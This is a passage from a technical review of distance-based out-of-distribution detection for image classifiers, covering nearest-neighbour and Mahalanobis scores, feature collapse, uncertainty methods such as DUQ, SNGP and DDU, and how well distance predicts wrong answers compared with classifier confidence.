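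Unusual training examples can hurt detection at larger *k* too. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that some training representations with extreme values were closer to some new images than to typical familiar ones. They pulled the extreme values back to a fixed percentile before storing the representations. With this change, the share of new images that nearest-neighbour distance missed fell by 5.65 percentage points on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

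A short distance to the *k*-th neighbour means that many training examples lie close by, so the score in effect estimates how dense the training data are in that part of the space. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding this score gives the same decisions as the ideal detector using that estimate, if novel inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions. Real novel inputs need not be spread so evenly, since a new breed of dog, for example, will probably fall next to the known breeds.

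*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to set the threshold by computing the *k*-th neighbour distance for every reference image, sorting the distances, and choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. With 50,000 reference images and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 47,500th distance. Because the threshold describes only the familiar data, it doesn't indicate how many new images will exceed it or what the model will do with them. Unlike the threshold ε in Plaut's algorithm, it doesn't limit the harm from acting when the distance is below it.

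### Comparing neighbours of particular classes

Two methods from 2018 also take account of which class the neighbours belong to. The trust score of Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, is a ratio:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

The trust score method first discards a share of each class's training examples from the sparsest regions, because these may be outliers. It then divides the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class by the distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class. Suppose an image is 1 unit from the nearest cat and 4 from the nearest dog, and no other class is closer. If the classifier predicts "cat", the trust score is 4. If it predicts "dog", the score is 0.25, which is a warning that the image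 is closer to a class other than the predicted one.

The ratio can miss novel inputs. An image 100 units from the nearest cat and 400 from the nearest dog also scores 4, although it resembles none of the stored images. The score was designed to check a classifier's answer, and Jiang and colleagues prove that high and low values indicate whether the classifier probably agrees with the best possible one. They found the score less effective in representations with many dimensions.

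*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the nearest training examples at every layer of the network and counts how many have a label other than the predicted one. Suppose it uses five neighbours at each of three layers. For an ordinary photograph of a panda, all fifteen might be pandas. If the photograph is manipulated so that the network labels it "school bus", the neighbours might be five pandas at the first layer, three pandas and two buses at the second, and five buses at the third. Eight of the fifteen then have a label other than "school bus". The method compares this count with the counts for held-out familiar images, and gives the prediction a low "credibility" if few of them had a count as high. On rotated images and images from unknown classes, credibility stayed below 10%, while the network's own confidence was between 20% and 50%.

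The method uses distance only to find the neighbours, so an image far from all the training data will still have high credibility if its nearest examples share a label at every layer. Papernot and McDaniel designed the method partly as a defence against deliberate manipulation, but how well it does that is a separate question.

### Which layer to use, and what it costs

The same formula gives different distances at different layers. Lee and colleagues found that early layers often detected new images better than the last one, so they combined layers. Most later work uses only the penultimate layer, whose output goes straight into the final classification. Sun and colleagues found that this layer did better on every test collection than a smaller layer that their training method adds after it. They think the penultimate layer preserves more information. Jiang and colleagues also found that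 later layers generally worked better for the trust score, but the score checks a class label, which later layers represent more directly.

In *X-Mahalanobis*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) return to mixing layers. They argue that intermediate layers contain signals the penultimate layer lacks, and they weight each layer by importance before measuring Mahalanobis distance in the combined representation. The choice of layer matters because training can map different inputs to nearly the same representation (feature collapse), after which no distance formula can separate them.

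Mahalanobis distance needs much less storage than nearest-neighbour distance. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the means and the covariance matrix come to about 6 million numbers, regardless of how many training images there are. Nearest-neighbour distance uses the stored representations themselves, which take about 2 billion numbers for a million images. But Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the ImageNet images worked about as well as the full set. With a standard network, their detector missed 54.3% of new images using the sample and 54.7% using the full set.

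Search was also fast enough to be practical. Running the network took about 7 milliseconds per image. Searching the full set added about 3 milliseconds, and searching the sample added no measurable time. The Mahalanobis detector in the same comparison took 36 milliseconds in total. Approximate search can handle billions of stored images in milliseconds.

Both measures can also be updated with new experience, which a learning agent needs. A nearest-neighbour detector stores each new example. For Mahalanobis distance, Lee and colleagues add a new class by computing its mean and adjusting the shared covariance, without retraining the network.

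### How well they detect new images

Most recent benchmarks use a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The detector has to distinguish ImageNet photographs held back from training from photographs in other collections whose categories are not in ImageNet. These benchmarks measure only novelty detection, so accepting an ImageNet photograph counts as a success even if the classifier mislabels it. They also don't test familiar categories from an unfamiliar source, such as a cancer on a Philips scan.

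The usual measure is the share of new images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. The papers call this a false positive rate because they count "familiar" as the positive result. "Miss rate" is clearer, since the error is failing to detect a new image. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of familiar images flagged as new, is fixed at 5%.

Results depend heavily on how close the new images are to the training images. Far OOD images differ from the training data in both content and style, while near OOD images show new categories that resemble the known ones. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026), a recent version of Mahalanobis distance missed an average of 20.6% of far images and 59.0% of near ones across twelve networks. Suppose a system that uses this distance to decide when to defer to a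 mentor receives 1,000 familiar images and 100 new ones. It sends the mentor 50 familiar images in either case, along with about 79 of the new images if they are far but only about 41 if they are near. In the near case, most of the images the mentor receives are therefore familiar.

The boundary between near and far is a matter of judgement, and Janiak and colleagues count iNaturalist as far while Liu and colleagues count it as near. Müller and Hein (2025) point out in *Mahalanobis++* that most of these collections contain some photographs of ImageNet categories, so some apparent misses are correct. NINCO, one of the near collections, has had such images removed.

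Plain Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness on smaller collections. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that it missed an average of 73% of the new images across four near tests with a small network, with an AUROC of 0.69. Adjusting the covariance matrix reduced the misses to 62% and raised the AUROC to 0.80.

It is less clear which of the two distances is better. On one ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues measured an average miss rate of 87% for Mahalanobis distance and 55% for nearest-neighbour distance. Müller and Hein found 50% for Mahalanobis and 68% for nearest-neighbour, using a different trained version of the same network design and partly different test images. Across all 44 networks they tested, Mahalanobis averaged 42.5% and nearest-neighbour 48.9%. The network's highest output probability, which requires no stored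 data, averaged 52.7%.

### When short vectors look familiar

Müller and Hein studied why Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. They traced much of the difference to the length of the representation vectors. If features followed a Gaussian distribution with a covariance shared across classes, nearly all vectors in a 1,024-dimensional space would have about the same length. In networks where the method did poorly, the lengths varied widely, both within and between classes.

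A single covariance matrix cannot describe such data. In the network SwinV2-B, images with long vectors got high novelty scores and images with short vectors got low ones, whether or not they were new. Many new images had short vectors and so were classed as familiar. The effect was most obvious on images that should be easy to detect, such as plain black or single-coloured pictures, which activate the network weakly and often give short vectors. The detector missed more than 10% of the examples for 10 of 17 kinds of artificial image with SwinV2-B, and for 14 of them with another network.

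Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, scales every vector to length 1 before estimating the means and covariance, and scales each new input's vector the same way. Sun and colleagues had already done this for nearest-neighbour distance. With SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis++ cut the miss rate on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, and both networks passed all 17 tests on artificial images. Over the 44 networks, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, the lowest of the sixteen methods compared. Scaling also lowered the average miss rate of the relative distance, from 41.8% to 38.9%.

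Three networks got slightly worse. Two of them were trained with a recipe that already produces vectors of regular length, which fits the explanation. The lowest average miss rate for any network was 17.7%, but after the correction SwinV2-B still missed 62% of the images in SSB-hard, a near collection.

### Why the network matters so much

Janiak and colleagues applied the same formulas to more than twenty publicly available image models, which are called backbones when another system uses their representations. The table gives miss rates for four of them. The near rate is the average for NINCO and SSB-hard, and the far rate is the average for iNaturalist and two other collections.

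| Backbone | Accuracy on ImageNet | Plain distance, near | Plain distance, far | Relative distance, near | Relative distance, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 84% | 46% | 11% | 45% | 15% |
| DINOv2 | 83% | 60% | 16% | 71% | 22% |
| BEiTv2 | 86% | 67% | 23% | 64% | 22% |
| EVA-02, trained on about 21,000 categories | 80% | 72% | 46% | 57% | 23% |

The most accurate of the four backbones did not have the best detection. Subtracting the background distance halved EVA-02's miss rate on far images but made DINOv2 worse on both near and far images. This relative distance generally helped most with backbones pretrained on a large dataset but not fine-tuned on ImageNet.

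Janiak and colleagues then looked for properties of the familiar data that predict how well the detector will do. One is local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of directions in which the data spread out around a point. It can be estimated from neighbour distances, because doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line, quadruples it if they fill a plane, and multiplies it by 1,024 if they fill ten dimensions. The other is how quickly the variation within a class drops off from its widest direction to its narrowest. A steep drop means members of the class differ mainly in a few ways.

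The product of the two numbers predicted performance well, though neither number did by itself. Its correlation with the miss rate was about 0.85 in magnitude, and backbones with a lower product missed fewer new images. Anyone choosing a backbone could compute the product from familiar data alone.

The reason it works is less clear. Janiak and colleagues describe a trade-off: if the data use few directions locally, classes have to be compact for detection to succeed, but if they use many, a new image has more ways to stand out. That does not obviously explain why a lower product should be better. The relation also changes within a single backbone. They stretched or shrank its vectors by dividing each one by a power β of its own length,

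$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}}$$

so that β = 0 leaves the vectors alone and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. A vector of length 100 becomes one of length 10 at β = 0.5. As β changes, the product usually rises to a peak and falls again, and their rule for choosing β then picks the peak, not the lowest value. For some backbones the curve has a valley instead, and the rule picks the bottom of it. They acknowledge that a pattern across backbones need not hold within one. The product is therefore better supported as a way of comparing backbones than as an explanation of what makes detection work.

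Choosing β by this rule reduced the average miss rate over twelve backbones from 36.0% with Mahalanobis++ to 35.3%, and the near miss rate from 59.0% to 57.8%. Nearest-neighbour distance had an average miss rate of 40.1% on the same tests. These differences between formulas are small compared with those between backbones, since the average miss rate with the plain distance ranged from 25% to 57% depending on the backbone.

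## What a representation keeps and what it discards

Every formula in the previous section is computed from the same list of numbers, the representation, so two inputs with the same representation get the same score. Mahalanobis distance can magnify a small difference between representations, but no formula can recover a difference between inputs that the network has discarded.

### When a distance of zero is dangerous

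Suppose an agent chooses antibiotics using two facts about each patient: the severity of the infection, *x*<sub>1</sub>, and whether the patient is allergic to penicillin, *x*<sub>2</sub> (1 for yes, 0 for no). None of the patients in the training data had the allergy. Because *x*<sub>2</sub> was always 0, the network that encodes the patients dropped it, and its representation is just *x*<sub>1</sub>.

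The agent has stored the record of a patient with severity 7 and no allergy, for whom the mentor chose penicillin. Now an allergic patient with severity 7 arrives. The mentor would choose another drug for this patient, with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster, while penicillin has a 95% chance. Local generalization requires the gap between those chances, 0.049, to be at most *L* times the distance between the two patients. In the original facts they are 1 apart, so any *L* of at least 0.049 is enough for this pair. In the representation they are 0 apart, so no *L* is large enough.

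The agent finds a stored penicillin case at distance zero and goes ahead. Neither lowering the threshold nor storing more patients without the allergy helps. A random check might get the mentor's correct answer, but the agent would then have two contradictory answers stored at the same point.

A network can map new inputs to the representations of familiar ones, a problem that *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls feature collapse. Feature collapse can improve accuracy on the training task, so ordinary training does nothing to prevent it.

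### Features that separate only the known classes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that classifiers can't be expected to keep features their training task doesn't require. They trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the representations of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

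Their general argument is that distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, not whether the input comes from a new source. They divide the resulting errors into two parts.

The first part comes from missing information. To estimate it, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell ImageNet photographs from new images, using labeled representations of both. A real detector never sees the new images in advance, so they treat this classifier as the best that any detector could do with those features. A distance could in principle do better, because it can draw curved boundaries and a linear classifier can draw only flat ones. The classifier failed to separate the harder collections cleanly in four standard networks, and it improved only slowly with larger networks. With the largest version of DINOv2, an image model pretrained on internet-scale data without labels, it still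 fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of categories that the standard ImageNet task leaves out.

The second part arises when the information is present but the distance uses it poorly. Suppose one batch of new images differs from the familiar ones only in direction A, and another batch only in direction B. The best distance for the first batch ignores B, which adds only noise, but that distance can't distinguish the second batch from the familiar images. The best distance therefore depends on which new images arrive, which isn't known in advance.

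Li and colleagues tested this by using the new images to choose the directions for Mahalanobis distance. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and in the two vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier. But 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding textures and iNaturalist photographs. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to cancel irrelevant directions using familiar data alone, helped little or not at all in the transformers.

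Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

There seems to be no published reply to the paper. Its evidence is most convincing for narrow classifiers and for new categories that resemble known ones. It doesn't show that distance is useless, since detectors built on broad ImageNet networks catch most far images. The paper also evaluates detectors by whether they flag images from a new source, which is not always what a user needs. A dog that the network represents as a cat will get the wrong label, but a cat photographed with an unfamiliar camera may get the right one because the network's representation discards differences between cameras.

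### Keeping too much

A representation can also keep too much. If the antibiotic agent's encoder also recorded the patient's room number and the time of day, two patients with the same infection and allergy could be far apart. The agent would ask about nearly everyone, and the extra dimensions would raise the number of questions further. The pathology models that group tissue images by medical centre have this problem in practice.

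Training data alone doesn't determine which differences a representation should keep. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a task with two features, both usually within a few units of zero, in which the label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second. The same training data could come from different settings, though, and the right response to a new input of (1, 1000) depends on what the second feature measures. If it is a medical measurement, a value of 1,000 is alarming and the system should flag it. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it.

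### Preserving distance in both directions

One proposed remedy is to require that distances between representations roughly follow distances between inputs. For an encoder *h* and a distance *d* between inputs, the condition is

$$K_{\text{low}}\, d(x,x') \le \lVert h(x)-h(x') \rVert \le K_{\text{high}}\, d(x,x')$$

with both constants above zero. Mathematicians call such an encoder bi-Lipschitz. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the lower limit prevents collapse, because different inputs must have different representations. The upper limit stops a small change in the input from causing a huge change in the representation.

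The distance-based agent depends on the lower limit. If local generalization holds for the inputs with a constant *L*, it also holds for the representations with the constant *L*/*K*<sub>low</sub>. An encoder that may shrink distances to a tenth of their original size therefore weakens the guarantee by a factor of ten. The antibiotic encoder has a *K*<sub>low</sub> of zero, so it provides no guarantee.

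The difficulty is then choosing *d*. The usual choice for images is straight-line distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of whether two pictures show similar things. An encoder that preserved this distance would have the same fault. The condition also can't hold for every possible input if the network compresses, say, the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph to 512. At best it holds for the images that occur in practice.

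### DUQ, SNGP and DDU

Three methods from 2020 and 2021 were designed to approximate the condition so that a network could estimate its uncertainty in a single pass. The main alternative was an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty, but it multiplies the computation required.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification). It gives each class a central point, predicts the class with the nearest centre, and treats the distance to that centre as the uncertainty. During training it adds the penalty

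$$\lambda \left( \lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c \rVert^2 - 1 \right)^2$$

where *K*<sub>c</sub> measures how close the input's representation is to the centre of class *c*, and λ sets the strength. The gradient measures how fast the sum changes as the input changes. The penalty therefore applies both when the network reacts too little and when it reacts too much.

With CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar data and house numbers as the new data, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927. An ordinary network scored 0.906 and an ensemble of five scored 0.933. Accuracy on the photographs fell from 94.2% to 93.2%.

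The penalty doesn't guarantee the lower limit, as its inventors acknowledge. If the sum rises one for one with *x*<sub>1</sub> and doesn't depend on *x*<sub>2</sub>, its gradient is (1, 0), which has length 1. The penalty is then zero even though the network has discarded *x*<sub>2</sub>.

SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), uses spectral normalisation, a technique that takes less computation and limits how much each layer can stretch distances. It works with residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its own input. If the correction can change distances by at most half, the layer multiplies them by between 0.5 and 1.5, so it can't map two different inputs to the same point. But this guarantee weakens with depth. After ten such layers, a distance might have shrunk to about a thousandth of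 its original size or grown 58-fold. SNGP also replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes DDU, which also uses spectral normalisation but keeps an ordinary classifier. After training, DDU fits a Gaussian to the representations of each class and treats low density as a sign that an input is novel. This is close to Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance matrix for each class.

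### What later tests found

DUQ proved hard to train on larger problems. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, could not get it to work on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that replacing the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation overcame the same difficulty on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

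Postels and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate right answers from wrong ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The spread of an ordinary network's output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.782. SNGP reached 0.833 and an ensemble 0.850, but DUQ scored 0.773 and DDU 0.673. On simulated street scenes with changing light and rain, DDU fell to 0.467, worse than guessing. The researchers' explanation is that features contain much information unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Stronger constraints did not reliably help either. On rotated digits, DUQ's scores got worse at ranking errors as the penalty increased.

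*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) confirmed that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduce collapse in small artificial examples. The constraints improved novelty detection on simple tasks but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or tissue images. They also reduced accuracy on shifted data. For example, a network that has learned to read uncoloured digits does worse on coloured ones if the constraint forces it to represent colour.

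In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) benchmarked each method's AUROC for novelty detection, and the results were mixed. They did not report DUQ on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
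| Ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

DUQ and SNGP did worse than the ordinary network in every comparison that included them. DDU helped on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it did slightly better on far images and much worse on near ones. The ImageNet networks started from ordinary pretrained weights, so the constraint may have been added too late to preserve information that earlier training had already discarded.

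### Why discarding differences also helps

Competence transfers because a network's representations discard differences that don't matter to the task. A network that represents a tumour the same way whichever scanner produced the image can apply what it learned from one scanner's images to another's. Forcing it to represent the scanner as well makes novel inputs easier to detect but can make its answers worse.

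Li and colleagues found such a cost when they trained a network to be uncertain about a large collection of unrelated images. It became better at detecting most collections of new categories, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar categories fell by more than 10%. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) treats novelty detection and transfer to new tasks as conflicting goals and assigns them to different layers. An earlier layer keeps varied features for transfer, while a later one used for detection compresses each class towards a single point, which is called neural collapse.

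That design uses compression to help detection, whereas *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that forcing each class into a tighter cluster harms it. Both results are possible, because compressing the familiar classes makes a new input stand out only if the network doesn't compress the new input along with them.

A network learns which differences matter from its training task, and a narrow task leaves many of them out. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, analyse networks trained on a single kind of image, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. They assume that training minimises

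$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

where *I*(*x*;*z*) is the information that the representation *z* holds about the input *x*, *I*(*z*;*y*) is the information it holds about the label *y*, and β sets the balance between them. Every training image is a tissue slide, so features that mark an image as a slide don't help to predict its label. Keeping them would increase the first term and leave the second unchanged. The ideal representation therefore contains nothing about them.

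Real networks don't compress this thoroughly, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the information directly. But the effect was large enough to cause failures in a network fine-tuned on colon tissue, where a nearest-neighbour detector set to catch 95% of handwritten digits also flagged 26.7% of ordinary tissue images. In DINOv2 without fine-tuning, the detector flagged almost no ordinary tissue images.

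### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Training on more varied data can lead a network to keep more information about its inputs. Charpentier and colleagues pretrained a network on either CIFAR-100 or ImageNet before training it to classify CIFAR-100 and estimate its own uncertainty. Pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised one method's detection score from 81.7 to 90.2 out of 100 and its accuracy from 76% to 82%.

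Fine-tuning on a narrow task can undo part of this benefit. Yang and colleagues compared DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning on ten narrow collections, including satellite images, food and playing cards. They tested both versions on images of a completely different kind and on held-out classes from the same collection. The table gives the average AUROC for nearest-neighbour distance.

| Representation | Different kind of image | New class, same kind of image |
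|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, unchanged | 0.996 | 0.651 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 0.910 | 0.758 |
| Unchanged DINOv2 as a first filter, then the fine-tuned version | 0.990 | 0.739 |

Fine-tuning made the network worse at detecting images of an unfamiliar kind but better at detecting images from a new class. The improvement fits Ren and colleagues' earlier result that fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 greatly improved the detection of CIFAR-10. That test involved new categories of everyday photograph, and fine-tuning sharpens the features that separate categories.

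Using both representations preserves most of each advantage, but many examples of new classes still go undetected, even at the better figure for them, 0.758. These may be the more dangerous cases for an agent, since an unknown disease on a familiar kind of slide is easier to overlook than a photograph of a digit.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) later measured the collapse itself in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, using effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the representations vary substantially. In six of eight narrow collections, a fine-tuned network with 2,048 features had an effective rank close to the number of classes. For colon tissue, which has six classes, it was 5.2. The two exceptions were photographs of rocks and of household waste, whose classes are varied enough that the network had to keep more directions. When the researchers fine-tuned DINOv2, its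 effective rank fell during training and its false alarms generally increased.

In nearly all the tests, the collapse was incomplete, and images from elsewhere still varied more than familiar ones in the directions the classifier had suppressed. This may be why Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies small differences, did better than nearest-neighbour distance on these images.

Yang and colleagues then trained the network to predict both the class labels and the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't separate the classes. For colon tissue, the effective rank rose to 12.1. When Mahalanobis distance was set to catch 95% of foreign images, it also flagged 13.9% of familiar ones, down from 25.6%, averaged over the eight collections. When the foreign images were new classes of the same kind of image, that share fell only from 70.1% to 59.1%. The researchers consider detecting such classes a largely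 unsolved problem, because they share so much with the old ones that repairing the representation can't fully separate them.

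## Whether distance predicts a wrong answer on a single input

Most of the detection figures so far measure how well a score recognises new images, not how well it catches wrong answers. When researchers test for wrong answers directly, distance usually does worse than the model's own confidence, though in some settings it does better or adds useful information.

### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

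Guérin and colleagues first simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every input from a new source and nothing else. They could do this because they knew where each image came from. They used three collections of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) and paired each with nine sets of novel inputs: three of unfamiliar classes, three of distorted images and three of deliberate attacks. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios.

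On unfamiliar classes, the perfect detector's median recall for errors was below 0.93, so in most of those scenarios it accepted more than 7% of the wrong answers. The wrong answers it accepted were all on familiar images. Recall was lower for distorted and attacked images, where the detector also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

The share of errors that a novelty detector misses depends on how common new inputs are. Suppose a classifier gets 94% of familiar images right and every image from an unfamiliar class wrong, and a detector perfectly separates the two kinds of image. If half of 10,000 images are new, the detector catches 5,000 errors and misses 300, or about 6%. If only a tenth are new, it catches 1,000 and misses 540, or about 35%. A benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and new images therefore understates the share of errors that novelty detection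 would miss where new images are rare.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Four used the network's outputs and two used its representations: Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features and rejects anything outside them. The monitors ranked differently at detecting errors than at detecting novelty. For example, Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for novelty, so someone choosing a monitor by its novelty results could have passed over the one that caught the most errors.

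They also removed misclassified training images from the reference data. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes. The change raised the average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision (the share of rejected answers that were wrong) stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small, but it makes sense to build an error detector's reference set only from inputs the model handles correctly, rather than from all the inputs it has seen.

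### Distance against confidence

Any distance should be compared with the classifier's confidence, its highest output probability, which takes no extra computation. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues compared the two, along with other scores, on six image collections. They judged each score by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among the answers the system keeps, averaged over all thresholds.

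The table gives that average for one type of network, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-100. Lower is better. For the third row, the network learned broad groups of classes without seeing one class in each group, and the test included those unseen classes. In the last three rows, every answer on a new image is wrong by definition, and the researchers left out errors on familiar images.

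| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted, for example by noise or blur | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen kinds within known groups | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance beat confidence only on two of the three tests with new classes, and by a few points. On unseen kinds within known groups, it left more than twice the error rate that confidence did. Results on the other collections were broadly similar. No published method beat confidence across the full range of tests, including those designed to catch errors.

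Earlier comparisons may have understated how well confidence predicts errors. When a network is very confident, its probabilities are so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, so those answers tie in the ranking. On CIFAR-10, standard 32-bit arithmetic cut the transformer's AUROC for errors from 0.949 to 0.859. Jaeger and colleagues avoided the problem by using 64 bits.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, repeated the protocol with 22 scores, including several newer ones. They grouped scores whose results did not differ significantly, to limit the effect of chance on the comparison. Scores based on output probabilities were still best at detecting errors on familiar images, in both convolutional networks and transformers.

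The best-performing scores for new images changed with the images' distance from the training data. In convolutional networks, scores based on the geometry of the representation became competitive as the images grew less like the training data. In fine-tuned transformers, the best-performing scores included some that measure how much of a representation is left over after reconstructing it from the main directions of the training data. Mahalanobis++, which scales vectors to length 1 before computing Mahalanobis distance, beat the plain version in 93% of comparisons on the main convolutional network but rarely reached the top group. On ImageNet models, it ranked first in 34% of tests, more often than any other score.

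Results on medical images are similarly split. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's summary, no score beat plain confidence across all sources of failure in a 2023 benchmark of silent failures (wrong answers given with high confidence). Feature-based scores lead on OpenMIBOOD, a medical benchmark for novelty detection. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes a medical benchmark in which no single score dominated.

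The largest recent test is on ImageNet. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 19 existing scores on five networks, testing each network on 77 shifted datasets: 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, a set of natural photographs that classifiers find hard, and a set of drawings and other renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting errors on three of the networks.

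| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.504 | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |

Confidence predicted wrong answers best on all three, followed by the trust score, which compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class. Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing on ViT-B/16, meaning that wrong answers tended to lie closer to the training data than right ones. The same formula was fairly informative on ConvNeXt-B, so the choice of network matters for catching errors as well as for detecting new images.

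These tests compare right and wrong answers within each shifted collection, so they give distance no credit for showing that the whole collection is unusual. That information would help a system that receives a mixture of ordinary and badly corrupted images.

### Where distance marks the limits of a model

Scientists who predict from measurements have long used distance to mark the region where a model applies, which chemists call the domain of applicability. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, adapted the idea to environmental maps, where a model might learn from a few dozen field sites and then predict values across a continent. Their example is a global map of soil worms that covers central Africa, although no training samples came from there.

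Their dissimilarity index starts from the predictor variables, such as temperature and rainfall. They divide each variable by its standard deviation and multiply it by its importance in the trained model, so that a difference in an irrelevant variable hardly counts. For a new location *k*, the index is

$$\mathrm{DI}_k = \frac{d_k}{\bar d}$$

where *d*<sub>k</sub> is the distance to the nearest training point and *d̄* is the average distance between pairs of training points. In their illustration, the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the average is 2.29, which gives an index of 1.07. The new location is then further from its nearest neighbour than two typical training points are from each other.

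To set a threshold, they used cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts (folds) and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. They calculated the index for every training point, measuring its distance only to points in other folds, and set the threshold at the value that 95% of the points fell below. Locations with an index below this threshold form the area of applicability. They claim that the error estimated by cross-validation holds, on average, inside this area.

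They tested it on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe. For each task, they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on data from 25 to 100 random sites. The model predicted a quantity they had calculated from real climate variables, so they knew its true value everywhere. Inside the area of applicability, the prediction error matched the cross-validation error almost exactly, with an average difference of 0.002. Outside it, the prediction error was considerably higher.

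This is some of the clearest evidence in favour of distance, and the setting helps to explain it. The climate variables determined the true value at each location, so no location was ambiguous, and errors came from having too few samples. Distance was also compared with a weak alternative, because the usual measures of a random forest's uncertainty need not grow outside the range of the data. The result concerns average error over an area, and doesn't show that the index can identify which of two locations in that area has the wrong prediction.

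According to *waywiser* (2023), the published version of the method sets the threshold at the 75th percentile of the training values plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 0.1 and 0.3, the threshold would be 0.6. The software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also counts the training points within the threshold, to avoid relying on a single nearest neighbour.

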